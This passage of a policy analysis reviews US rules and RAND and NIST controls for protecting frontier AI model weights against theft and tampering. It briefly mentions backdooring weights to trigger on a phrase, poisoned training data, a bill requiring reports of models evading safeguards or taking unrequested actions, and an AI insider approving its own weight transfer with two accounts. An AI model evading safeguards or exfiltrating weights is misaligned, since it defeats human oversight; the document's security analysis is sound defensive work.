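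An attacker might want to alter the weights rather than steal them, for instance to make the model behave badly whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. SP 800-171 barely addresses this. SP 800-172 requires companies to verify important software, but a weight file is data, so the requirement may not cover it. A developer can sign the finished file and check the signature each time a machine loads it. This would reveal later changes, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had corrupted the training data, because the model would already be compromised when the developer signed it.

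It is also unclear which attackers the standards would stop. NIST didn't design SP 800-171 around a particular attacker. SP 800-172 does name one class, advanced persistent threats, but these range from capable criminal groups to the best intelligence services, and NIST doesn't claim its requirements would stop all of them. RAND counts the physical signals that equipment gives off among the ways to get at weights, but neither standard requires shielding to contain those signals. A company could therefore meet both standards without showing that it could withstand an attack by a leading state.

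### What Section 1513 orders

Congress avoided the CUI problem by writing a new definition in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the relevant text. It defines "covered" AI as an AI system that the Pentagon has acquired, together with all the associated components involved in developing and deploying it. Model weights are on the list of components, so they are covered without anyone having to show that they are government information. The list also includes source code, training data, methods and algorithms, and the software used to evaluate the system.

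The section requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for such systems. The framework must address insider threats, theft, tampering, poisoned training data and counterfeit parts, and its security requirements must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that the framework legally binds contractors.

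Congress required protection for the most capable systems similar to that of national security systems, the government systems that handle classified information or support intelligence and military operations. This standard is far more demanding than the moderate baseline behind SP 800-171. But Congress also directed the Pentagon to use existing standards, extend existing programs such as CMMC, and design any additional requirements for software in general where feasible. The existing contractor requirements can therefore provide only part of the framework, and the Pentagon would have to add much stronger controls to meet the standard.

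The law also requires the Pentagon to tailor the requirements narrowly, as far as practicable, to each technology and to what the company does with it, so a firm that only stores weights might face different rules from one that trains models. The Pentagon must consider the costs and benefits for the military, national security and US technological leadership, and must weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security gained. For example, it would have to compare the research time lost by moving experiments into an enclave with the reduced chance of a theft. The section gives no method for making that comparison, which leaves officials a great deal of discretion.

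### Whom the section leaves out

Section 1513 applies only to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI, so it doesn't cover developers that have no federal customers or sell only to civilian agencies. If the Pentagon obtains a model through a cloud company, the cloud company may be the only one that has an agreement with the Pentagon. The purchasing regulations could extend the duty to the developer through its contract with the cloud company, as the existing clause does for subcontractors, but the section doesn't explicitly require this.

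The definition also depends on what the Pentagon has acquired. A developer's newest model may be its most valuable and dangerous asset for months before anyone outside the company can buy it. Until the Pentagon acquires that model, its weights don't clearly fall within the section, even if the developer has a large contract for an older one.

The framework covers the hosted service and the fine-tuned model better than the CUI rules do, although some doubt remains. The Pentagon receives only answers from a hosted model, so a developer might argue that the Pentagon has bought a service rather than acquired the system. That argument seems weak because Congress expressly included companies that host covered AI. The developer could argue more plausibly that the framework applies only to the copies that serve the Pentagon. But the definition includes all components involved in developing the system,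 and the base weights are the most obvious one. A broad reading would cover the developer's main copy, and the Pentagon could settle the matter by adopting that reading in its regulations.

If it did, the effects might spread beyond military work. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts that the contract rules will influence security standards in the wider AI market and may create de facto industry standards. This is more plausible for weights than for CUI. A contractor can confine its CUI to a separate network, but a developer that must protect every copy of a model can't isolate them all this way, because it often sells the same model to the Pentagon and to other customers.

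### What the Pentagon had done by late 2026

The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell notes. The framework must contain its own timetable, but the only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the Pentagon's progress update to the congressional defense committees was due. The Pentagon appears to have published neither a framework nor a proposed contract rule by late November. It could have sent the update to the committees privately, since the law doesn't require publication.

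The political signals pointed toward fewer requirements. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast the law's balancing test with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo, which declared that "speed wins". They expect the Pentagon to favor speed and argue that Congress may have to press it to take the security risks seriously. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on cyber defense that explicitly rejected a licensing regime for AI development, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

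Six weeks later, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments under CMMC. The suspension doesn't cancel Section 1513, which lists CMMC as only one of the programs to build on, and the older contract clause could still include new requirements. But an AI framework attached to CMMC while the outside assessments are suspended would rely on companies to assess themselves, unless the Pentagon made an exception for AI developers.

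Section 1512 of the same law covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Pentagon had 180 days to adopt a department-wide security policy that addresses threats such as tampering and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model by sending it many requests. The Pentagon also had to review its practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026, including on any new legal powers it needed. The section doesn't require anything of private developers, but the report would be a natural place for the Pentagon to ask for authority over them.

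Another provision, Section 6601, could help developers that have no contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Developers would not have to follow the guidance, but it could fill gaps in the NIST standards because the agency knows more about state attackers than most companies do.

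### The 2027 defense bill

Congress was still working on the next defense authorization act in November 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee proposal from May for a rapid deployment framework to put AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their becoming publicly available. The proposal requires security testing and integration with the Section 1513 framework. Thirty days is a short time to examine how a developer protects its weights across several data centers, so the Pentagon would probably have to rely on earlier assessments. The proposal encourages this by calling for reuse of previous authorization documents.

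The House passed its version of the act on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. That version includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An amendment filed in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems, but filing an amendment doesn't make it part of the bill.

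The Senate version has more provisions on AI security. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists sections on security standards for AI agents, prototypes of secure AI data centers, and insider-threat reporting by large AI contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed grants to help small businesses and newcomers pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. It approved the bill in June, a month before the Pentagon suspended outside assessments.

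These provisions may change or disappear. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, and as of November 17 the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) attributes the uncertainty mainly to disputes over the defense budget and military action against Iran, along with the coming change of control in Congress. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the defense spending bill at the same time.

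### The October 2026 Senate bill

A separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, also covers insider-threat reporting. According to Vincent, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October. It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet certain other conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to issue the reporting rules.

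Covered companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, who has access to the weights, and whether anyone has gained unauthorized access to them or copied them out. They would also report concerning behavior by the models themselves, such as evading safeguards or taking actions that nobody requested. The bill sets three time limits:

- A company must report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it.
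- It must report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material.
- It must certify at least every 90 days that the information it has given the Pentagon remains accurate and complete.

Reports like these would give the government information that outsiders now have to guess at. The quarterly certificate could also have legal force, because a contractor that knowingly misstates its security may face a claim under the False Claims Act. But a company can report only the thefts it discovers, and the 72-hour reporting period doesn't start until it discovers them.

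Each of the four contracts from 2025 was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon may spend much less. If the final rule counted only actual spending, a leading developer could have one of these contracts and still fall below the $100 million threshold.

The bill pairs mandatory reporting with voluntary security guidance. A developer that let 2,000 employees copy its weights would have to disclose that they had access, but it wouldn't have to reduce the number.

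## Cloud authorization and classified contracts

Two other regimes apply to companies that do business with federal agencies. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that hold agencies' data, and the National Industrial Security Program covers companies that handle classified information. Both involve more outside checking than most defense contractors now face. But both exist to protect the government's information, and companies join them only to get government business.

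### How FedRAMP works

The General Services Administration runs FedRAMP so that each agency doesn't have to investigate the same cloud service from scratch. The provider documents its security once, an outside assessor checks it, and any agency can reuse the results. An official at each agency still has to decide whether to accept the risk of using the service. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, many people wrongly believed that a FedRAMP authorization made that decision for the whole government. The program now calls the authorization a "certification" and has replaced its three impact levels with lettered classes.

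An impact level reflects how much harm a breach of the agency's data would do. Each level has its own baseline of SP 800-53 controls, and the counts below are from the baselines FedRAMP issued in 2023.

| Impact level | Harm from a breach | Controls | Class since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 156 | B |
| Moderate | Serious | 323 | C |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 410 | D |

Class A is an entry stage for newcomers. The control counts are a weaker measure of strictness than they used to be, because the 2026 rules removed most of the values FedRAMP had set for the blanks in these controls. For example, a control may require a company to cut off a departing employee's access within a certain time, but the company now usually picks that time.

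Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider chooses and pays its assessor, as defense contractors do under CMMC. FedRAMP lets assessors advise the provider on improving its security, but expects them to test the provider's explanations independently and report disagreements plainly.

After certification, the provider has to keep showing that its security works. FedRAMP used to call this continuous monitoring, but concluded that most people equated the term with vulnerability scans. Its replacement, "Ongoing Certification", covers more kinds of weakness, and a provider that neglects it loses its certification. FedRAMP also abolished the lists of planned repairs that providers had to keep, because providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. Providers now list the weaknesses they have accepted.

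A newer route called 20x, announced in March 2025, relies less on written descriptions of controls. Providers instead show that they meet a set of "Key Security Indicators", using automated checks where possible. FedRAMP (2026) requires applicants' evidence to show the state of the service as they verified it within the previous seven days. This could reveal a misconfigured server long before an annual assessment would.

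FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 31 as the opening date for 20x applications in Classes B and C, and June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the older route, Rev5. Class D still depends on Rev5, although FedRAMP proposed requirements for a 20x pilot at that level in October.

### Which developers hold an authorization

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets customers build its models into their own software, had received 20x Moderate authorization. The authorization came through the pilot program, since FedRAMP did not announce the first full 20x certification in Class C until November. It covers separate versions of the two products, and these versions lack some commercial features, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

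Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* describes Claude for Government as authorized at FedRAMP High. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Enterprise, its ordinary business product, has no FedRAMP authorization. An outside firm has instead attested that Claude Enterprise meets SP 800-171 Revision 3, so Anthropic offers it for controlled unclassified information.

Agencies can also use models through a cloud company that holds the authorization. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock FedRAMP High* lists services from Amazon and Google that offer Claude at the FedRAMP High level. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reported that Amazon's government cloud also obtained approvals for Meta's models in June 2025. An agency can therefore use a model at FedRAMP High even if its developer has never put its own systems through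 the process.

### Does the boundary include the master copy?

An authorization boundary surrounds all the components that an official approves as one system. FedRAMP no longer uses the term in its own assessments because an agency's boundary always includes some of the agency's equipment. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) proposed a simpler test, and a slightly reworded version is now in force in the *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026). Providers must include in an assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

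The copy of the weights used to answer an agency's requests is clearly in scope, because it runs on machines that handle the agency's data. The master copy and the training cluster normally don't handle that data. When FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing AI chat services, it required them to keep anything a model learned from a customer's data inside that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. The master copy is therefore in scope only if it is likely to affect the agency's data.

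Stealing the master copy of the weights from a research server wouldn't let a spy read, change or block access to government documents. But someone who alters the master copy before the developer deploys it might make the government's version leak documents or give false answers, so an assessor would have good reason to ask how the developer checks the weights on their way into the government service. Even so, the rule doesn't mention weights or training, and the provider decides what belongs to its offering, under rules meant to keep the scope narrow.

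FedRAMP therefore protects the serving copy. It may offer some protection against tampering with the master copy, but it does almost nothing to prevent that copy's theft. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They noted that agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude through approved clouds although the developers hadn't applied the full set of controls to their internal development systems.

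The FedRAMP assessment covers even less of the developer's network when another company hosts the model. If the hosting company depends on one of the developer's systems that could affect federal data, it must document how it uses that system and what it has done to reduce the risk, but it doesn't have to make the developer meet the FedRAMP baseline.

### What a classified contract adds

Claude is also available in Amazon's Secret region, a cloud for information classified as Secret. Companies that handle classified information come under the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules (32 CFR Part 117) become binding through contracts that involve such information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees most of these companies.

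A company first needs a **facility clearance**, the government's decision that it may have access to classified information. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs the access. The company must be organized under US law, and its most senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat program all need personal clearances.

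For a **personnel clearance**, the government investigates a person and decides whether to trust them. Only US citizens are eligible, though in rare cases a foreign national with special expertise can receive a limited authorization up to the Secret level.

The program also limits **foreign ownership, control or influence**. A company has to report foreign interests, including any foreign holding of 5 percent or more in a class of its shares. A developer that raised money from a foreign sovereign wealth fund might have to agree to restrictions before it could receive a clearance. The restrictions range from a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters to an arrangement in which cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares.

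Government inspectors review cleared companies and can have their clearances withdrawn. Each company must also inspect itself every year, and its most senior manager must certify the result.

These measures would protect model weights well, but they apply only to classified information. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. As with CUI, weights that a company trained for its own business don't ordinarily qualify, although a version trained on classified records probably would.

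### What a developer can reproduce by itself

A developer could adopt some of these measures without a contract.

| Element | What the company can do alone | What only the government can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Build guarded rooms and appoint security staff | The clearance, and the access to classified information that depends on it |
| Personnel clearance | Check work history, references and criminal records | A search of intelligence records and an official decision |
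| Foreign ownership limits | Refuse investors or deny them board seats | A judgment informed by intelligence about the investor |
| Inspection | Hire outside testers | Inspectors with legal power over the company |

The personnel investigation is the hardest part for a company to replace. A company can call a candidate's former employers, but it can't search intelligence files for the candidate's contacts with a foreign service. Applicants for a government clearance also commit a crime if they knowingly lie on the form. The draft SL5 standard includes vetting tiers that a company runs itself, which are meant to fill part of this gap.

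Requiring clearances for access to weights would also be very disruptive for a workforce with many foreign nationals. Suppose 500 people at a developer can read the weight file and 200 of them aren't US citizens. Nearly all of the 200 would lose access, including long-term permanent residents. The 300 citizens might wait months for background investigations, and some would be denied clearance. The developer could instead have a few dozen cleared employees run the enclave that holds the weights while everyone else submits experiments to it.

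A developer that voluntarily adopts the citizenship rule risks breaking the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from refusing to hire refugees and many permanent residents because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Citizenship is also a crude test of who might steal the weights, since a disgruntled or bribed employee can be a citizen. The background investigation probably adds more security than the citizenship requirement does, and a rule written for weights could require the investigation without requiring citizenship.

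### RAND's proposal to authorize developers

Mitch and colleagues propose closing the gap in FedRAMP by authorizing the developer as well as the cloud service. Under their "SecureAI Authorization", the White House budget office would issue a policy, and a new clause in the federal purchasing rules would require every AI system that agencies buy to come from an authorized developer. An AI office within FedRAMP would run the program. The program would aim to prevent tampering and unauthorized access to weights, including during development, so it would cover the systems that today's assessments can leave out.

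| Tier | Example of data the model handles | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret information | SL5 |

The office would choose the tier, and the developer would pick an accredited assessor to test its security. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval. An authorization might last two years, with a new assessment after any major change to the model. If a developer failed to fix a problem, the office could bar it from new federal work or revoke its authorization.

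The tiers are a flawed way to protect weights because they depend on the agency's data and its use of the model. A developer that sells a very capable model only for personnel work would need SL3 at most, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief as those of a model used to analyze intelligence. The High tier could be too strict, because it requires SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. If the program enforced that tier before developers could meet it, agencies would have no authorized model for secret work.

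The program's main weakness is that a company can decline federal business. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it limits how strict the requirements can be, since demanding too much would drive developers away and leave agencies without access to the best models. A developer with mostly private customers could decline if its federal income didn't justify the cost of SL4, or it could sell to agencies only at the Low tier. The same RAND report outlines mandatory standards that would remove this choice, but they would need an act of Congress.

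### When the government ends the contract

The government can also withdraw from contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others that run national security systems to end, as far as the law allows, certain AI contracts involving companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

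The memorandum names no company. In an analysis published by Mondaq, a law firm concludes that the terminations are aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic was over such limits.

A terminated contractor must still protect or return any classified information it holds. But the agency can no longer use the contract to demand better protection for the company's weights, which remain just as useful to a foreign intelligence service. If the agency canceled the contract over usage restrictions, it also can no longer threaten to cancel it over poor security.

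The terminations don't necessarily end all of a developer's government work. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, subject to risk-reduction measures and closer oversight. The order also doesn't cover civilian agencies' ordinary systems, so a company could lose its military work and still sell a FedRAMP-certified product elsewhere in the government.

The memorandum could also help developers that have no contract. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials until early October to form security partnerships with "willing" private companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence and help with vetting staff and securing data centers. Help with vetting would be especially valuable, because developers can't reproduce a government investigation. But developers can refuse, and the memorandum doesn't require those that accept to adopt any particular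 control.

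## RAND's control set for Security Level 3

The rules for controlled unclassified information and for cloud services are designed to protect government data, and they protect model weights only when the weights are on the same machine as that data. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 controls for protecting the weights themselves, adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog. The controls are meant to protect against organized cybercrime and insiders, the attackers that define the third of RAND's five security levels.

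RAND (2024) presented its earlier benchmarks only as guidelines. The new control set is a "standardized framework", which is much closer to something an assessor could check line by line, but it is still not binding.

### From attack vectors to controls

The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's 2024 list had 38 vectors, and removing the eight that scored lowest for criminals and insiders leaves 30, so RAND has probably revised the list or the scores since then. Selecting by feasibility keeps a company from spending its first year defending against exotic attacks while criminals can still get in through an unpatched server.

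The set has more than eight controls for every attack vector on average, but one control usually helps against several attacks. Limiting who can read the weight file, for example, hinders both a bribed employee and a hacker who has stolen an employee's password.

SP 800-53 comes with three baselines for federal systems: low (149 controls), moderate (287) and high (370). If RAND counts controls the same way NIST does, its set is smaller than the moderate baseline and omits at least 108 of the controls in the high one. Some of the most useful controls for protecting weights aren't in any of the three baselines, so the smaller size doesn't make RAND's set weaker for this purpose. Dual authorization, for example, is left to each organization to add if it chooses.

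A few standard controls can increase the risk of theft. The moderate baseline calls for backups and an alternate storage site, and each backup of the weights is another copy that a thief could take. A developer still needs backups, since retraining a lost model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could keep one encrypted backup under the same access rules as the original and require two people to unlock it.

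Experts haven't agreed on a starting point for this kind of tailoring. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to protect unreleased weights with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, an approximate equivalent such as SP 800-172, or the high baseline of SP 800-53. The Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes and leaves the choice of controls to the company, while the high baseline prescribes hundreds of controls. Two developers could therefore both follow this advice and end up with very different security. A single list of 262 controls would at least remove that ambiguity.

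### An outside attack and an inside one

The following two examples use controls from the public catalog to show how the controls in a list like this counter an attack. They don't reproduce RAND's selection.

A criminal group might discover that a developer's public service runs a program with a known flaw in the machine learning stack, the software used to train and run models. In 2024, RAND estimated that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in that stack, compared with more than 80 percent for the most capable states. A well-funded criminal group's chance would presumably fall between the two.

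The first controls are meant to remove the flaw before anyone uses it. The developer keeps an inventory of its software, scans it for known weaknesses and installs security updates within a set time. If the developer takes 30 days to install an update, the criminals have that long to use the flaw. The developer can also uninstall programs that the service doesn't need, so that flaws in them can't be used.

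If the group breaks in anyway, the next controls limit what it can reach. The server that receives customers' requests shouldn't be able to read the weight file, so the group has to attack a second machine behind it. It then has to get the weights past the limit on outgoing data, and the monitoring software may raise an alarm. RAND recommends this kind of redundancy, but the layers have to be independent. If one administrator's account controls the updates, the network limits and the logs, a thief with that account's password can defeat all of them.

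In an insider attack, a competitor might offer a researcher money to steal the weights. Most of the controls above would not stop her, because she has a valid password and a legitimate reason to work with the model.

The developer's first chance to stop her is before it hires her. The catalog requires organizations to screen people before giving them access, and to screen them again under conditions that the organization chooses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are inadequate for the threats that AI laboratories now face. It also points to remote-hiring schemes in which applicants lie about who they are. But even a good check wouldn't catch our researcher if she decided to steal only after she was hired.

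The more useful controls therefore guard against an employee who may turn dishonest later. She can submit experiments to the enclave, but she can't read the whole weight file. Two other people must approve moving a copy out. Her workstation doesn't accept removable drives, and the system records each attempt to reach the weights. When she resigns, the company cuts off her access within hours, because people who are leaving have a motive to take the weights and little time left to do it.

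*AI Security Priorities* warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. That is plausible for documents, such as the thousands of pages of AI trade secrets that a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing for China's benefit. Stealing a weight file would take longer, even with a valid password, because of the limit on outgoing data.

Some of these controls also work when the insider is an AI model running on the developer's own network. A company can't run a background check on a model, but it can deny the model direct access to the weight file and require two humans to approve a transfer. The rule would have to require two people rather than any two authorized accounts, because a model that controls two accounts could otherwise approve its own request.

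### A control before and after tailoring

The catalog's control on reviewing audit records, which FedRAMP reproduces on its website, requires little until an organization fills in its blanks. The right-hand column of the table shows one way to tailor it for a weight enclave.

| Part of the control | In the catalog | Possible version for weights |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review the records | The organization decides | Software checks them continuously, and a person looks at each alert within an hour |
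| What to look for | Inappropriate or unusual activity, as the organization defines it | Any person reading the whole weight file, any transfer without two approvals, and outgoing data above the daily limit |
| Who receives the findings | People or roles that the organization names | The security team and an insider-threat officer who doesn't report to the head of research |
| When to change the level of review | When information from police, intelligence or other sources shows a change in risk | The same, and also before a major model release |

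A company could follow the catalog version of the control by checking its logs every three months for failed logins and sending the results to the research manager. These checks would never find our researcher, because her password works. If the research manager were the thief, the manager would receive the findings about their own activity.

Setting these values centrally also has a drawback, since a number that suits one company may not suit another. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a separate tool, sets a 90-day retention period for camera footage and access logs from computing facilities. The rule is clear and an assessor can check it in an afternoon, but a company that discovers a break-in after six months will have lost the footage from when it began. The tool does give a reason for each control, which helps a company see when the number no longer serves its purpose.

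### Six to 12 months

RAND designed the controls to be implemented incrementally over six to 12 months. A company would have to put about five controls in place every week to finish in a year, or about ten a week to finish in six months. Many will already exist in some form, because any large software company has passwords, locked doors and a way of installing updates. The difficult controls are likely to be the much smaller number that change how researchers work or require the company to rebuild part of its network.

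The order in which a developer adopts the controls matters because the weights remain exposed until the controls are in place. Earlier revisions of SP 800-53 gave each control a priority code to help organizations decide what to do first, but NIST dropped the codes in the current revision, so anyone who adapts the catalog has to decide the order themselves. In 2024 RAND named several measures that developers should take first, including moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, starting an insider-threat program and hiring outsiders to test the company's defenses by attacking them.

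Stray copies of the weights are a sensible place to start because controls on the official file don't protect them. Finding and deleting them also requires no new hardware, so the work can begin in the first week.

RAND considered all of its 2024 priorities feasible within a year, although none was widely used. Two and a half years later, leading developers still seem to fall short. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither was "fully"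 at SL3.

The new control set had been public for only three months, so this isn't a fair test of it. But it does suggest that "feasible within a year" means feasible for a company that puts security ahead of other work. These companies were also training new models and adding data centers in the same period, and every new site needs the controls in place before it receives any weights.

### What the controls cost

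According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closing the industry's security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, although developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated. A developer with a FedRAMP authorization has already done some of the paperwork but would still have to apply the controls to its training cluster and research servers.

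Rosen expects better security to slow the development of models, because companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see. She was discussing defense against states, so the slowdown at SL3 should be smaller. It also depends partly on how companies implement the controls. Suppose researchers request 40 weight transfers a day and each of the two approvers spends five minutes on a request. The approvals take less than seven hours of staff time a day, which a large company can easily spare. The delay is a bigger problem. If each request waits in a queue for three hours, 40 experiments a day start three hours late, and the researchers will look for a way around the rule.

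Automatic approval for routine transfers inside the enclave would avoid most of this delay. A badly designed control may slow research more and protect less than a well-designed one with the same name, so the number of controls is a poor guide to their effect on research.

### What SL3 leaves exposed

A company could implement all 262 SL3 controls and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, because RAND reserves defense against states for SL4 and SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for SL5. The insiders covered by SL3 include a disgruntled employee acting alone, but not one trained and equipped by an intelligence service, which counts as a state operation. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced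 techniques.

Controls that protect only the weights leave a developer's training methods exposed. RAND researchers describe these methods as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief who can't copy the weight file may try to steal the methods instead.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST has its own project to tailor SP 800-53 for AI. It began in the summer of 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. In October 2026 NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name, because an executive order of September 29 told agencies to use the new term. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project plans overlays for five uses:

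- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chat assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The first four are mainly for organizations that use AI. For example, a bank that runs a chat assistant needs to protect customers' data but often has no copy of the weights. The fifth is the natural place for rules on a developer's own weights, and NIST lists weights among the components the project will address.

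However, the plan for that overlay is modest. NIST (2025) describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 to practices in two other NIST documents, one on secure software development and a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and says the work depends on resources. A mapping would show which controls support which practice, but not necessarily how many people may read the weights or how much data may leave the network. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls with supporting guidance, so a mapping alone would not meet that definition.

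Progress has also been slow. NIST had planned to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and to cover one use at a time. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) assumes an organization already has the moderate baseline, then matches attacks on AI to controls and tailors those controls. The method would also work for frontier weights, but NIST started with a different kind of system. When NIST last updated the project page, on October 20, the only overlay documents listed were the concept paper and the outline, and there was no overlay for developers.

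An older NIST publication does cover weights. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's advice on writing secure software to the development of AI models. It tells developers to keep weights, reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and other sensitive parts in the same protected storage as their source code, and to protect weights from unauthorized access and changes.

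SP 800-218A covers development but not deployment or operation, so it leaves out the public service where copies of the weights run all day. It is also voluntary. Booth and colleagues call it a starting point and "not a checklist to follow", and they expect each organization to weigh risk, cost and feasibility and choose the practices that suit it.

| | RAND's SL3 set | NIST's developer overlay | SP 800-218A |
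|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Stop criminals and insiders from stealing weights | Connect SP 800-53 to existing advice for AI developers | Make AI development more secure |
| Form | 262 adapted controls | Probably a mapping | Practices and tasks to adapt |
| Status in late 2026 | Published in August | No draft | Final since July 2024 |

RAND's set is the most useful of the three for a developer that wants to protect its weights now. NIST has much more authority because federal agencies and their contractors already build on its standards, and a finished NIST overlay would be far easier to write into a purchasing rule than a RAND report.

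### Is a long list the right tool?

Critics of checklists would object that 262 controls reward paperwork. A company that has implemented 261 of them could report 99.6 percent compliance, but if the missing one is the limit on outgoing data, a thief who gets into the enclave can copy the weights in an afternoon. Staff collecting screenshots for an assessor also have less time to look for weaknesses the list doesn't cover.

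The flexible approach in SP 800-218A avoids this problem, but it leaves the choice of controls to a company that would bear only part of the harm from a theft. It also makes companies hard to compare. Rosen, for instance, judged that two developers fall short of SL3 but gave no public list of what they lack. With a common list of controls, an assessor could name the ones a company lacks, and the company could dispute specific findings. RAND made a similar case for its 2024 benchmarks, which it hoped companies would use to judge their own security and decide whether to invest more.

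How an assessor treats the controls matters more than how many there are. The Pentagon's cybersecurity program for contractors scores some requirements higher than others and doesn't let companies postpone the most important ones. A control list for model weights could do the same. It could also require a simulated theft, in which a hired team tries to get a dummy weight file out of the enclave. If the team succeeded, the company would fail the assessment, however good its documents were.

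There is little evidence yet on which controls make the most difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it treats leaks as a separate problem. So nobody can compare developers whose weights were stolen with those whose weights weren't. The choice of controls rests on expert judgment and experience with other kinds of theft. Simulated attacks are probably the best available way to test that choice.

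The objection that the list will age is harder to answer. SL3 is defined by the attackers it should stop, and those attackers will improve. If criminals can buy hacking tools that only states used to have, a company that still has all 262 controls may no longer be at SL3. Some settings will go out of date sooner. For instance, a daily limit on outgoing data would become too loose if researchers found a better way to shrink weight files.

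Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". If a government took that advice and copied the 2026 list into law, the list could go out of date like the contractor rules, which still use a NIST revision from 2020. It might do better to pass a law that requires protection against criminals and insiders and lets an agency update the list of controls without new legislation.

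## The SL5 draft standard against state attackers

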